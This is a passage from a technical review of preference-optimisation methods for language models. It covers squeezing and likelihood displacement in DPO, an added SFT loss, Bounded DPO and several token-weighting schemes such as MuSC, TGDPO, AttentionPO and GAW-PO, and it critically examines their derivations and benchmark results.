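Squeezing is worst when the rejected response was already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also finds squeezing in vision-language models when the rejected response is easy to dismiss. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to the push against rejected answers, which grows fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. It proposes a training method that limits this curvature.

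Avoiding squeezing requires a rejected response that the model might well have written, while a low CHES score requires one that the model represents differently from the chosen response. MuSC uses the model's own answers, which should help avoid squeezing but doesn't guarantee a low CHES score.

Ren and Sutherland address this by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with a model that had ordinary SFT. After both models had four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. After six passes, these win rates fell to 67% and 54%.

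### Adding an SFT term

A more common remedy, which MuSC also uses, is to add the SFT loss for the chosen response. When a model was trained this way in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the reward of its chosen responses stayed between −0.072 and +0.052, while the reward of its rejected responses fell to −14.2. Almost the whole margin came from making the rejected responses less likely. The study did not include a run without the SFT term, so it doesn't show how far the reward of the chosen responses would otherwise have fallen.

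Razin and colleagues did make that comparison in their refusal experiment. The SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals more. Removing pairs with too little contrast can therefore be safer and use less compute than correcting for them during training.

The right strength for the SFT term is hard to find. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the SFT term's upward push on the chosen response stays constant while DPO's fades. With the common settings of $\beta=0.1$ and an SFT weight of 1, the SFT push is 20 times as large as DPO's even at the start of training. In the paper's analysis of a single pair, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 left DPO's problem in place, 1 worked well, and 10 pulled the model far from the reference. MuSC's weight of 0.1 may therefore be too small to prevent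 displacement, although its $\beta$ and data are different.

### Limiting the influence of the rejected response

Cho and colleagues propose Bounded DPO (BDPO), which replaces the model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the current and reference probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\log\big(1-\lambda+\lambda q_l\big)\Big).$$

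Here $\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)$ is the chosen response's implicit reward, as in DPO, and $q_l$ is the rejected response's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. With $\lambda=0.5$, the sum $1-\lambda+\lambda q_l$ can't fall below one half, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. Once it nears that limit, the loss can fall much further only if the chosen response becomes more likely. In the example with probabilities of 40% and 10%, the good outcome lowers the BDPO loss from 0.693 to 0.652, but the bad outcome raises it to 0.698. More generally, if training on a single pair lowers this loss at every step, the chosen response's probability stays at or above $1-\lambda$ times its original value.

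Cho and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 models after training them with SFT on the chosen responses. The IFEval columns show the average of four versions of the benchmark's accuracy score. DPOP is another variant, which adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was at the start.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
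| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

BDPO did best on every test, but the differences are small. For both model sizes, it met every constraint in only 14 more of IFEval's 541 prompts than DPO did under the strict rule. The researchers ran each configuration once and reported the best settings for each method.

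In a separate experiment, Cho and colleagues trained the smaller model on 1% of UltraFeedback, or about 640 pairs, for 100 passes. DPO made both the chosen and rejected responses less likely, while the other three methods made the chosen one more likely. When asked to solve $X^2+3=12$, the DPO model kept repeating the same equation, and the model with the SFT term produced a string of meaningless fractions. The BDPO model reached the right answer, despite a faulty step. The training was far more aggressive than MuSC's, with 50 times the learning rate and 100 passes instead of two, so the experiment shows the danger of overtraining on a small dataset more than the danger of small datasets themselves.

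BDPO may also remove some of what makes rejected responses useful. Apart from the fading factor that both methods share, its push against the rejected response starts half as strong as DPO's and is about a twentieth as strong once the response is 20 times less likely. A 200-token response reaches that point when the probability of each token has fallen by an average of only 1.5%. After that, training consists mostly of imitating the chosen response. MuSC's answers are written by the model itself, so imitating them would teach it little. Training with BDPO on MuSC's pairs and recording both responses' probabilities would show whether preventing displacement is worth the weaker signal.

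## Weighting tokens by the model's uncertainty

Bounded DPO limits the push against a rejected response as a whole, whereas MuSC's weights change the push on each token.

Suppose a rejected water notice of 100 tokens meets four constraints but comes from "the management" when the instruction asked for the caretaker. Perhaps four tokens carry the mistake, but ordinary DPO pushes down the probability of all 100. Some of the unwarranted pushes cancel, because the upward and downward pushes are equal where the chosen and rejected notices open with the same words, and because acceptable wording appears in both chosen and rejected responses over many pairs. Weighting all tokens equally therefore mostly adds noise, which matters more when there are few pairs.

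A rough calculation shows how much data token weighting could save. If every token adds the same amount of independent noise to the gradient, and only four of the 100 tokens carry information about the mistake, ignoring the other 96 would cut the noise's standard deviation to a fifth without losing any signal. Ordinary DPO would need 25 times as many pairs for the same precision. No real method can find those four tokens perfectly, but even partial success could save a lot of data.

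Some mistakes can't be traced to particular tokens. If a notice leaves out the apology, no word in it is wrong, and only the apology in the chosen notice shows what was missing. Similarly, when a notice exceeds its length limit, no single word causes the error.

### Writing as a series of decisions

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) rederives DPO by treating each token as a separate decision. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the decision is the next token, $y_t$. Each token has a reward $r(s_t,y_t)$. The Bradley–Terry formula applies to the total rewards of the two responses, and the objective still penalises moving away from the reference model, with strength $\beta$.

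Let $V(s)$ be the value of a state, meaning the most reward that the model can expect from there onwards, after subtracting the penalty. A finished response has a value of zero. The best model reweights the reference model one token at a time:

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s_t,y_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)}{\beta}\right).$$

$V(s_t)$ does the job that $\beta\log Z(x)$ did in the original derivation, which is to make the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

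$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,y_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

A token's log-ratio thus reflects the reward it earns plus any change in the prospects for the rest of the response. Adding up these equations over a whole response cancels every value except the first:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,y_t)=V(s_0)+\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

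Both responses start from the same prompt, so $V(s_0)$ cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one of their totals from the other, leaving the DPO loss.

For example, suppose a two-token response has a reward of 0 for its first token and 2 for its second, and that the value is 1.2 at the start and 1.7 after the first token. The scaled log-ratios are then 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8, the total reward minus the starting value. The first token gets credit despite having no reward because it raised the value.

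A token weight enters through the penalty. If the penalty in state $s_t$ is $\beta c(s_t)$ instead of $\beta$, every step above still works, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_t c_t^{w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^{w}\mid s_t^{w})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^{w}\mid s_t^{w})}-\beta\sum_t c_t^{l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^{l}\mid s_t^{l})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^{l}\mid s_t^{l})}\right),$$

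where $w$ marks the chosen response and $l$ the rejected one.

A larger weight pushes harder on a token at the start of training, but it also makes the penalty stricter, so the token's log-ratio has to change less overall. With $\beta=0.2$, a token that should contribute 0.4 to the margin needs a log-ratio of 2 at a weight of 1, but only 1 at a weight of 2. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) see the stricter penalty as a safeguard against over-training on the most important tokens. In a run of about 62 updates, like MuSC's, the stronger initial push probably matters more.

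Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that ordinary DPO can already represent the preferences that follow from any set of token rewards, so weights can only help the model find a good solution from limited data. A comparison of whole responses doesn't show which tokens earned the reward, since moving some of it from one token to another can leave both responses' totals unchanged. *TokenRatio*, a paper on token-level preference training, similarly criticises methods that split a whole-response comparison across tokens for leaving the best choice at each step implicit.

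With enough data, DPO may find the important tokens on its own. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they then changed the salary from 38k to 250k and "entry level" to "management". The model's token log-ratios changed at both errors and hardly anywhere else. This is only an illustration, and TL;DR has tens of thousands of pairs, so it doesn't show that 2,000 would be enough.

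### How MuSC sets the weights

MuSC's weights use entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p_v$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v.$$

It is 0 when the model is certain, 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, and 1.39 when four are.

Huang and colleagues calculate two entropies at every position in a response. $H_{\text{full}}$ is the entropy when the prompt is the full instruction, and $H_{\text{red}}$ is the entropy when the prompt is the reduced instruction, from which they have removed some constraints. The text of the response up to that point stays the same. The weights are

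$$c_t^{w}=\min\!\left(2,\frac{H_{\text{full}}}{H_{\text{red}}}\right),\qquad c_t^{l}=\min\!\left(2,\frac{H_{\text{red}}}{H_{\text{full}}}\right).$$

In both cases, the numerator is the entropy under the instruction that produced the response. Huang and colleagues call the division "calibration" and intend it to remove uncertainty unrelated to the dropped constraints, such as a choice between two equally fluent phrases. The cap of 2 stops extreme ratios from disrupting training.

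| Entropy, full instruction | Entropy, reduced instruction | Weight if chosen | Weight if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.33 | 2 (3 before the cap) |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 2 (3 before the cap) | 0.33 |

The method only runs the existing responses through the model under both instructions, so it needs no outside model or further text generation.

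### Which tokens get the largest weights

The weights in the top row of the table seem backwards. Huang and colleagues reason that if the model is confident under the full instruction and unsure under the reduced one, the token fits the full instruction and may reflect the dropped constraint. They conclude that it needs a larger weight in a rejected response and a smaller one in a chosen response. The formula therefore gives the largest penalty to the good parts of a rejected response, and the least credit to the words in a chosen response that satisfy the dropped constraint.

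A more favourable reading is that entropy describes a position, not the word that fills it. Suppose the dropped constraint is the signature, and a notice has reached the words "Signed, the". The model might give these probabilities to the next word:

| Next word | Full instruction | Reduced instruction |
|---|---|---|
| caretaker | 90% | 20% |
| management | 5% | 50% |
| office | 5% | 20% |
| landlord | 0% | 10% |
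| **Entropy** | **0.39** | **1.22** |

At these probabilities, a notice written from the reduced instruction has the wrong signature 80% of the time, and the formula correctly doubles the penalty on the mistake. In the other 20% of cases, the notice has the right word, "caretaker", but the formula still doubles the penalty because the entropies are the same.

The second case does limited damage because pushing down a word lowers its score in proportion to one minus its probability, as in the earlier squeezing example. This factor is 0.1 for "caretaker" and 0.95 for "management", so the misplaced penalty on "caretaker" is only about a tenth as strong as the penalty on "management". Squeezing may even help here, because pushing down "management" moves probability towards "caretaker", the model's most likely word. The rejected half of the formula could therefore work, though not quite for the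 reason Huang and colleagues give.

MuSC's weighting of chosen tokens is harder to defend. Huang and colleagues treat high entropy as a sign that a token may not fit the instruction, yet they give a chosen token more weight as its entropy under the full instruction rises. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) provide separate evidence against this in *Se-DPO*. They measured how much each token's log-ratio varied during the second half of DPO training and found a rank correlation of 0.86 with the reference model's entropy. To reduce noise, weights should therefore fall as entropy rises. In MuSC, only the weights of rejected tokens fall as entropy under the full instruction rises. A possible defence of the chosen weights is that the model has more to learn where it is uncertain.

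Ratios are also misleading when both entropies are tiny, as they often are in the middle of a word. Entropies of 0.001 and 0.003 produce the same weights as 0.3 and 0.9, even though in the first case the instruction makes almost no difference to the next token. The cap limits how large a weight can get, but a weight can still fall close to zero.

Finally, the weights affect words that the two responses share. If both notices open with "Dear residents", ordinary DPO doesn't push the probability of that opening up or down. With weights of 0.33 in the chosen notice and 2 in the rejected one, the shared words get a net coefficient of −1.67, so training makes them less likely even though the pair gives no evidence against them.

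### What the proof covers

Huang and colleagues offer a proof that $\beta$ can vary from token to token. They let $\beta$ depend on both the state and the token, but one step of the proof moves it outside a sum over all possible next tokens, which is valid only if $\beta$ depends on the state alone. A $\beta$ based on entropy meets this condition, because the model's uncertainty is fixed before it picks a token.

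MuSC's weights, however, also depend on whether the response is the chosen or the rejected one. Before either response begins, the state is just the prompt, yet the weight might be 0.33 for the chosen response and 2 for the rejected one, so it can't be a function of the state alone. The two responses then have different penalties, which give them different starting values that may not cancel.

The leftover can be large enough to matter. For example, a one-word answer might have two options, with rewards of 1 and 0, to which the reference model assigns equal probability. With $\beta=0.2$, the starting value is then 0.95 at a weight of 0.33 and 0.75 at a weight of 2. This difference of 0.2 is as large as the effect of a log-ratio of 1 at the normal weight. The proof therefore supports weights that depend on the state, but it doesn't support the weights MuSC uses.

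Other researchers make weaker claims for similar formulas. Huang, Li and colleagues attach weights to each response and derive only a "near-optimal" model. Zhao and colleagues call their loss an approximation. They optimise each position separately, ignoring the value of later positions, so terms are left over even with fixed weights. They limit these terms by making the weights in each response average 1, which MuSC doesn't do. An approximate loss can still train a model well, but if MuSC's loss is approximate, the case for its weights rests on experiments.

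### Entropy against other measures

Huang and colleagues tried replacing entropy with three other measures. The perplexity of a single token is one divided by its probability. Pointwise mutual information measures how strongly a token is associated with its context. KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities differ between the two instructions. They tested these measures on the preference-trained Llama 3 and Qwen2 models.

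| Basis for the weights | Llama 3, CFBench all met | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2, CFBench all met | Qwen2, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.24 | 21.07 | 0.36 | 15.53 |
| Perplexity | 0.32 | 22.99 | 0.43 | 19.31 |
| Mutual information | 0.29 | 21.92 | 0.43 | 17.42 |
| KL divergence | 0.31 | 21.86 | 0.42 | 18.73 |
| Entropy | 0.34 | 23.74 | 0.46 | 20.38 |
| Entropy without calibration | 0.28 | 21.49 | – | – |

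Entropy scored highest in every column. Huang and colleagues explain that perplexity and mutual information depend only on the token the model wrote, not the whole distribution, and that KL divergence measures distance rather than confidence.

Entropy's CFBench lead for Llama 3 is doubtful, because the entropy row appears to be the same model that the main results list with an instruction rate of 0.30. If 0.30 is correct, perplexity and KL divergence both beat entropy on that measure. Entropy's win-rate leads of 0.8 to 1.9 points for Llama 3 are also small given 805 test questions and a single training run.

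The perplexity result is another reason to doubt that the gain comes from finding the tokens that break constraints. If Huang and colleagues put perplexity into the same ratio, a rejected "management" in the signature example would have a weight of 0.1, while a rejected "caretaker" would reach the cap of 2. Training would then penalise the right word far more than the wrong one, yet the trained model did almost as well as with entropy.

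The evidence for calibration is even weaker. All five scores in the Llama 3 row without calibration, including three not shown here, match those in the published paper's row for DPO with no token weights, trained on instructions that the model wrote itself. At least one of the labels is probably wrong, so we can't use the comparison to tell what calibration contributes.

### Removing the weights

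The most useful test is to train on the same preference pairs without the token weights. Huang and colleagues did this on the preference-trained Llama 3 model with DPO, SimPO and IPO, using both the WizardLM instructions and instructions the model generated itself.

| Instructions and method | CFBench all met, no weights | CFBench all met, weights | AlpacaEval 2, no weights | AlpacaEval 2, weights |
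|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM, DPO | 0.30 | 0.30 | 20.96 | 23.74 |
| WizardLM, SimPO | 0.31 | 0.31 | 22.02 | 23.28 |
| WizardLM, IPO | 0.30 | 0.32 | 22.04 | 24.56 |
| Self-written, DPO | 0.28 | 0.32 | 21.49 | 23.87 |
| Self-written, SimPO | 0.30 | 0.31 | 19.59 | 22.92 |
| Self-written, IPO | 0.33 | 0.37 | 20.42 | 23.18 |

Most of the improvement on constraints comes from the pairs alone, which raise the instruction rate from 0.24 to an average of 0.30. Adding the weights raises the average to 0.32. The weights make no difference to the rate with DPO on the WizardLM instructions, the combination that MuSC used for the SFT-only models.

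The win rate shows the reverse. It averages 21.1 without weights, almost the same as the starting model, and 23.6 with them. All six differences favour the weights, but each is within or close to the margin of error, and they are not independent evidence because the runs share a starting model and test questions.

This is an odd result for a method meant to focus training on constraints. One explanation is that the weights make the updates smaller, so the model keeps more of its general ability. Each response usually fits its own instruction better than the other version, so the model may often be more certain under the response's own instruction, which would put many weights below 1. Huang and colleagues don't report the average weight, so this is a guess.

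*GAW-PO* (2026) describes a different way to weight rejected tokens and tests it against controls. One control gave every rejected token the same weight of 0.489, the average of the method's own weights. Another drew each token's weight at random between 0 and 1. The constant weight restored much of the stability that ordinary DPO lacked, so a smaller push against rejected responses helped by itself. But the method's own weights scored 2.09 points higher overall than the constant weight and 3.36 points higher than the random ones.

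Huang and colleagues report no such controls. Multiplying all the weights by a constant is the same as changing $\beta$, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the choice of tokens from that of the overall strength of training. They also report that the loss falls faster with weighting, but weighting changes the loss itself, so the two curves aren't directly comparable. Repeating the runs with constant weights, shuffled weights and an inverted ratio would show whether it matters which tokens get large weights.

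### Knowledge, mathematics and coding

Training on constraints could damage other abilities, so Huang and colleagues checked for this on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), the mathematics test GSM8K, and HumanEval (164 short programming problems).

| Model and training | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3, before training** | 68.29 | 79.08 | 59.15 |
| WizardLM, no weights | 67.80 | 77.71 | 60.98 |
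| WizardLM, weights | 68.17 | 77.41 | 62.80 |
| Self-written, no weights | 67.97 | 78.62 | 56.71 |
| Self-written, weights | 68.24 | 79.23 | 62.20 |
| **Qwen2, before training** | 70.76 | 83.09 | 75.61 |
| WizardLM, no weights | 70.63 | 84.53 | 73.78 |
| WizardLM, weights | 70.46 | 84.38 | 75.78 |
| Self-written, no weights | 70.81 | 82.94 | 71.34 |
| Self-written, weights | 70.63 | 84.09 | 75.61 |

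MuSC did little harm with or without the weights. MMLU scores changed by at most half a point. The largest drop with the weights was 1.7 points, for Llama 3 on GSM8K. The paper divides the sum of three scores by four, so its printed averages are too low, but this doesn't change the ranking.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the weights reduce the loss of general ability. The evidence comes mainly from HumanEval, where the weighted version did better in all four comparisons by about 2 to 5.5 points, or only three to nine programming problems. On GSM8K, the weights raised both models' scores with self-written instructions but slightly lowered them with WizardLM instructions. On MMLU, they slightly raised Llama 3's scores and slightly lowered Qwen2's.

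Coding may be unusually sensitive to token weights, since one wrong token can break a program. The largest gap in *GAW-PO* was also in coding, where the constant weight scored 12.95 points below the method's own weights on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests. The mathematics scores mostly differed by no more than normal variation between runs.

### The missing test on SFT-only models

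All these ablations used preference-trained models, so they don't show how much the weights contributed to the gains of the UltraChat and Tulu models. If the weights added 2.5 points to the win rate, as they did on average for Llama 3, they would account for about half of the UltraChat model's gain and a third of the Tulu model's, but the true shares could be quite different.

An SFT-only model may also have fewer near-zero entropies than a preference-trained one, which could make MuSC's ratios less erratic. Ren and Sutherland found that DPO concentrates probability on a model's most likely tokens, so preference training may make a model more certain at most positions. But an SFT-only model also follows constraints less reliably, so its most likely word is less often the one that the full instruction calls for. In the signature example, if the model's most likely word were "management" even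 under the full instruction, lowering the probability of a rejected "office" would mostly make "management" more likely.

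## Other ways to set token weights

MuSC takes its token weights from the model's uncertainty about the next word. Other methods get them from comparing two models, from attention, from matching tokens between the two responses in a pair, from gradients, or from statistics of the training batch. Several have been tested on SFT-only models, but with far more pairs than MuSC's 2,000.

### A contrast between two models

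If a model trained on preference pairs gives "caretaker" a much higher probability than a model without that training, this suggests that the word helped make the chosen water notice better. TIS-DPO uses this kind of comparison. In the version that *GAW-PO* describes, it trains one model on the pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs reversed, then weights each token by the gap between the two models' probabilities for it. SePO trains one extra model on part of the data and compares it with the reference model. It then trains only on the tokens that stand out in that comparison, in effect giving the others a weight of zero.

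Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, use a similar contrast but keep every token. Their method has three steps:

1. Train the starting model with ordinary DPO.
2. For every token in the pairs, calculate the implicit reward that this first run gave it, $\hat r_t=\beta_1\log\big(\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\big)$, where $\beta_1$ is the first run's $\beta$.
3. Return to the starting model and train it again, with the weights

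$$c_t^{w}=1+\alpha\,\hat r_t,\qquad c_t^{l}=1-\alpha\,\hat r_t.$$

If the first run made "caretaker" more likely, the word is rewarded more in a chosen notice and penalised less in a rejected one. MuSC can't make this distinction from its entropies. Using the first run this way requires a second training run.

The researchers tested TGDPO on Llama3-8B-SFT-Mixture, an SFT-only model, with the UltraFeedback dataset of about 61,000 pairs. They also tried a version that takes its token rewards from a SimPO run. The table gives win rates, which are not corrected for length in the AlpacaEval 2 column.

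| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.0 | 6.2 | 16.3 |
| DPO | 9.9 | 10.2 | 19.5 |
| SimPO | 16.4 | 21.4 | 27.5 |
| TGDPO, rewards from DPO | 12.8 | 13.8 | 20.0 |
| TGDPO, rewards from SimPO | 26.9 | 25.3 | 31.9 |

With rewards from DPO, TGDPO beats plain DPO by 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, 3.6 on Arena-Hard and 0.5 on MT-Bench. The weights probably did not produce these gains, because the formula makes them almost equal to 1. A token that the first run made 7.4 times as likely has a log-ratio of 2, so with the settings used, $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta_1=0.1$, its weight in a chosen response is only 1.04. TGDPO also had a learning rate 40% higher than DPO's, which could easily have mattered more than the weights.

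The same puzzle arises in their tests on the preference-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A 7.4-fold change there gives a weight of 1.01, yet TGDPO scored 43.9 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 34.8 for DPO with the same $\beta$. Either the code used larger weights than the formula gives, or something else differed between the runs.

The version with SimPO's rewards did much better, beating DPO by 17 points on AlpacaEval 2. But it used a $\beta$ of 0.01, while the DPO baseline used 0.1. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same reduction in $\beta$ alone raised plain DPO's score from 34.8 to 41.7. Zhu, Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings by grid search, but they don't report a DPO run on the SFT-only model at the lower $\beta$. They also don't report answer lengths, so longer answers could account for some of the gain.

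The derivation has a gap like the one in MuSC's. When tokens have different weights, the normalising terms of the two responses no longer cancel. Zhu, Chen and colleagues drop the remainder, arguing that adding a constant inside the function $\sigma$ doesn't change which model is best. This is true for a single pair, but the remainder varies between pairs, so dropping it changes how much each pair counts. For a pair with a remainder of 2, keeping the term would lower the initial gradient factor from 0.5 to 0.12. A length penalty inside $\sigma$ also varies between pairs, and it can change which model is best.

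### Attention from a model acting as judge

Attention weights describe how much each earlier token contributes to a model's calculation at a given position. Huang, Li and colleagues' method, AttentionPO, assumes that the tokens with the most attention during a judgement are the ones that matter for quality. It sets the weights as follows:

1. The starting model reads the prompt and both responses, labelled A and B, and has to name the better one with a single letter. The prompt doesn't reveal which response the dataset prefers.
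2. The researchers record the last layer's attention from that letter's position to each token in the responses, averaged over the layer's parallel attention units.
3. They repeat this with the responses in the opposite order and average the two results.
4. They rescale the attention $A_t$ within each response so that the average weight is 1:

$$c_t=|y|\,\frac{A_t}{\sum_q A_q},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response.

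Models tend to put a lot of attention on the first token regardless of its meaning, so the method resets that token's weight to 1 and rescales the others to keep the average unchanged. It needs no extra model and only two additional forward passes per pair.

The resulting weights are far more uneven than MuSC's. In the chosen responses, the token with the most attention received 12.4% of the total on average. In a response of average length (269 tokens), that share would be a weight of about 33, whereas MuSC caps weights at 2.

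Huang, Li and colleagues report that verdict words such as "True", "No" and "Positive" were among the most heavily weighted tokens. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the tokens' shares of the weight in each response must add up to one. In a ten-token answer, the average share is 10%, so the 12% share for "True" may only show that the word tends to occur in short answers.

They trained an SFT-only Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs. The model had been fine-tuned on UltraChat, like one of MuSC's two models. The table shows averages over three evaluations of each trained model. It includes two other token-weighting methods, OTPO and TI-DPO, along with SimPO, which doesn't select tokens.

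| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | MT-Bench score | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.61 | 4.15 | 5.49 | 9.72 |
| DPO | 21.90 | 17.02 | 6.58 | 38.31 |
| AttentionPO | 21.74 | 20.53 | 6.54 | 50.79 |
| OTPO | 22.44 | 13.58 | 6.22 | 45.57 |
| TI-DPO | 8.33 | 4.23 | 5.32 | 9.79 |
| SimPO | 29.78 | 27.23 | 6.10 | 46.03 |

AttentionPO beat DPO by 12.5 points on Arena-Hard but made no difference to the length-controlled win rate or MT-Bench. On an SFT-only Mistral 7B model, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 18.56 to 22.39 and the Arena-Hard score only from 12.45 to 13.88, but lowered the MT-Bench score from 5.85 to 5.36.

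Length may explain part of the Arena-Hard gain. AttentionPO's answers on that test averaged 1,157 tokens and DPO's 921, and the paper gives no length-corrected score for Arena-Hard. The researchers argue that verbosity isn't the cause, because AttentionPO's answers were no longer than those of the starting model and other baselines. The starting model's answers were longer still, at 1,254 tokens on average, but it won only 10% of its comparisons. So length alone isn't enough to win, but it could still help a model whose answers are already good.

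Training settings are another possible cause. The DPO model in the table is an existing checkpoint from Meng and colleagues, with settings tuned for DPO. AttentionPO used its own tuned $\beta$ of 0.005 and the best of several checkpoints. Since its token weights average 1 in every response, making them uniform would turn the method into ordinary DPO. The missing control is therefore a DPO run with AttentionPO's settings and checkpoint rule.

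Taking the attention from a different model gives better evidence that the weights matter. The SFT-only model reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.97 when trained with attention from the stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 21.55 when trained with its own. Its Arena-Hard score was also higher, at 58.21 compared with 49.72. Both runs used the same pairs, and both sets of weights averaged 1, so a simple change of scale can't explain the difference. The difference may still reflect how concentrated the weights were, because a few very large weights produce larger updates than many moderate ones.

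This result also suggests a limit on how well AttentionPO works for SFT-only models. The method uses the model's attention when it reaches a verdict, even if the verdict is wrong, and an SFT-only model may be a poor judge. Taking the attention from a preference-trained model improves the weights but makes the method depend on an outside model.

### Matching tokens across the two responses

A rejected response often repeats much of the chosen one, so comparing the two could show where they differ in substance. OTPO does this with optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Let $h_i^{w}$ and $h_j^{l}$ be the model's internal vectors for token $i$ of the chosen response and token $j$ of the rejected one. A transport plan $\Gamma$ assigns an amount $\Gamma_{ij}$ to each pair of tokens, at a total cost of

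$$\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\,\lVert h_i^{w}-h_j^{l}\rVert.$$

Further terms prevent the plan from being all zeros. A chosen token's weight is its row sum, $\sum_j\Gamma_{ij}$, and a rejected token's weight is its column sum. Large distances are penalised, so tokens with a close counterpart in the other response get more weight.

This could be a disadvantage for constraints. If only the chosen notice apologises, the words of the apology may have no close counterpart in the rejected one, so the method would give little weight to the words that satisfy the constraint.

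AAO, another matching method, instead lowers the weight of tokens with a close match. It compares token vectors from before the model processes any context. As *GAW-PO* points out, a wrong number in a rejected calculation can therefore count as shared text just because the same digit appears somewhere in the chosen one.

Neither approach has a clear advantage over DPO. In Huang, Li and colleagues' test, OTPO gained 7 points on Arena-Hard, but its length-controlled win rate was about the same as DPO's and its MT-Bench score was lower. Its uncorrected win rate fell by 3.4 points, which suggests that its answers became shorter, so longer answers are unlikely to explain the Arena-Hard gain. The test used the settings from OTPO's original experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. OTPO needs no extra model. In the *GAW-PO* experiments, AAO averaged 40.52 and DPO averaged 41.02.

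### Sparing tokens that the chosen response needs

GAW-PO examines how making a particular rejected token less likely during training would affect the chosen response. A token's gradient is the direction in which the model's parameters would move to make that token more likely. If a rejected token's gradient points the same way as the chosen response's, pushing down the token's likelihood also pushes down the chosen response's likelihood. This is one way likelihood displacement can arise.

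The method calculates all its weights before training:

1. Attach a small set of additional parameters to the starting model, so that measuring gradients is affordable. These parameters are never trained.
2. For each pair, find the direction $g_{\text{pair}}$ that makes the chosen response more likely. Average these directions over the dataset to get $g_{\text{all}}$.
3. For each rejected token, multiply its gradient $g_t$ by both directions and keep the larger result.
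4. Convert the results into weights:

$$s_t=\max\big(g_t\cdot g_{\text{pair}},\;g_t\cdot g_{\text{all}}\big),\qquad c_t^{l}=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_q|s_q|}\right).$$

Every chosen token keeps a weight of 1.

Suppose three tokens in a rejected notice have scores of 4, 0 and −2, and 4 is the largest absolute score in the notice. Their weights are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.62. The formula limits weights to between 0.27 and 0.73, so even the most harmful token gets less than three quarters of its usual penalty.

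The smaller penalties also apply when both responses start with the same words. GAW-PO raises the probability of those words with a coefficient of 1 and lowers it with a coefficient of at most 0.73, so the model partly learns to imitate the chosen response, much as it does with an added SFT term.

In one of the printed examples, the prompt asks for only a JSON array, but the rejected response wraps the array in a code block. The marker that opens the code block has a high weight. In another example, where the prompt doesn't forbid the marker, it has a low weight. Training on constraints needs weights that depend on the prompt in this way, although a few examples don't show how often this happens.

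The starting model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, is SFT-only despite the "Instruct" in its name. The researchers trained it on about 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, with three runs per method. The average score was 39.86 before training, 41.02 after DPO, 41.34 after TIS-DPO and 41.99 after GAW-PO. GAW-PO's largest gains over DPO were 4.4 points on a set of hard reasoning tasks (BBH) and 3.4 on a coding test (LiveCodeBench), and its largest loss was 3.5 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The benchmarks don't include open-ended answers scored by a judge or a dedicated test of instruction following.

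Calculating the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but the weights can be reused for any number of runs.

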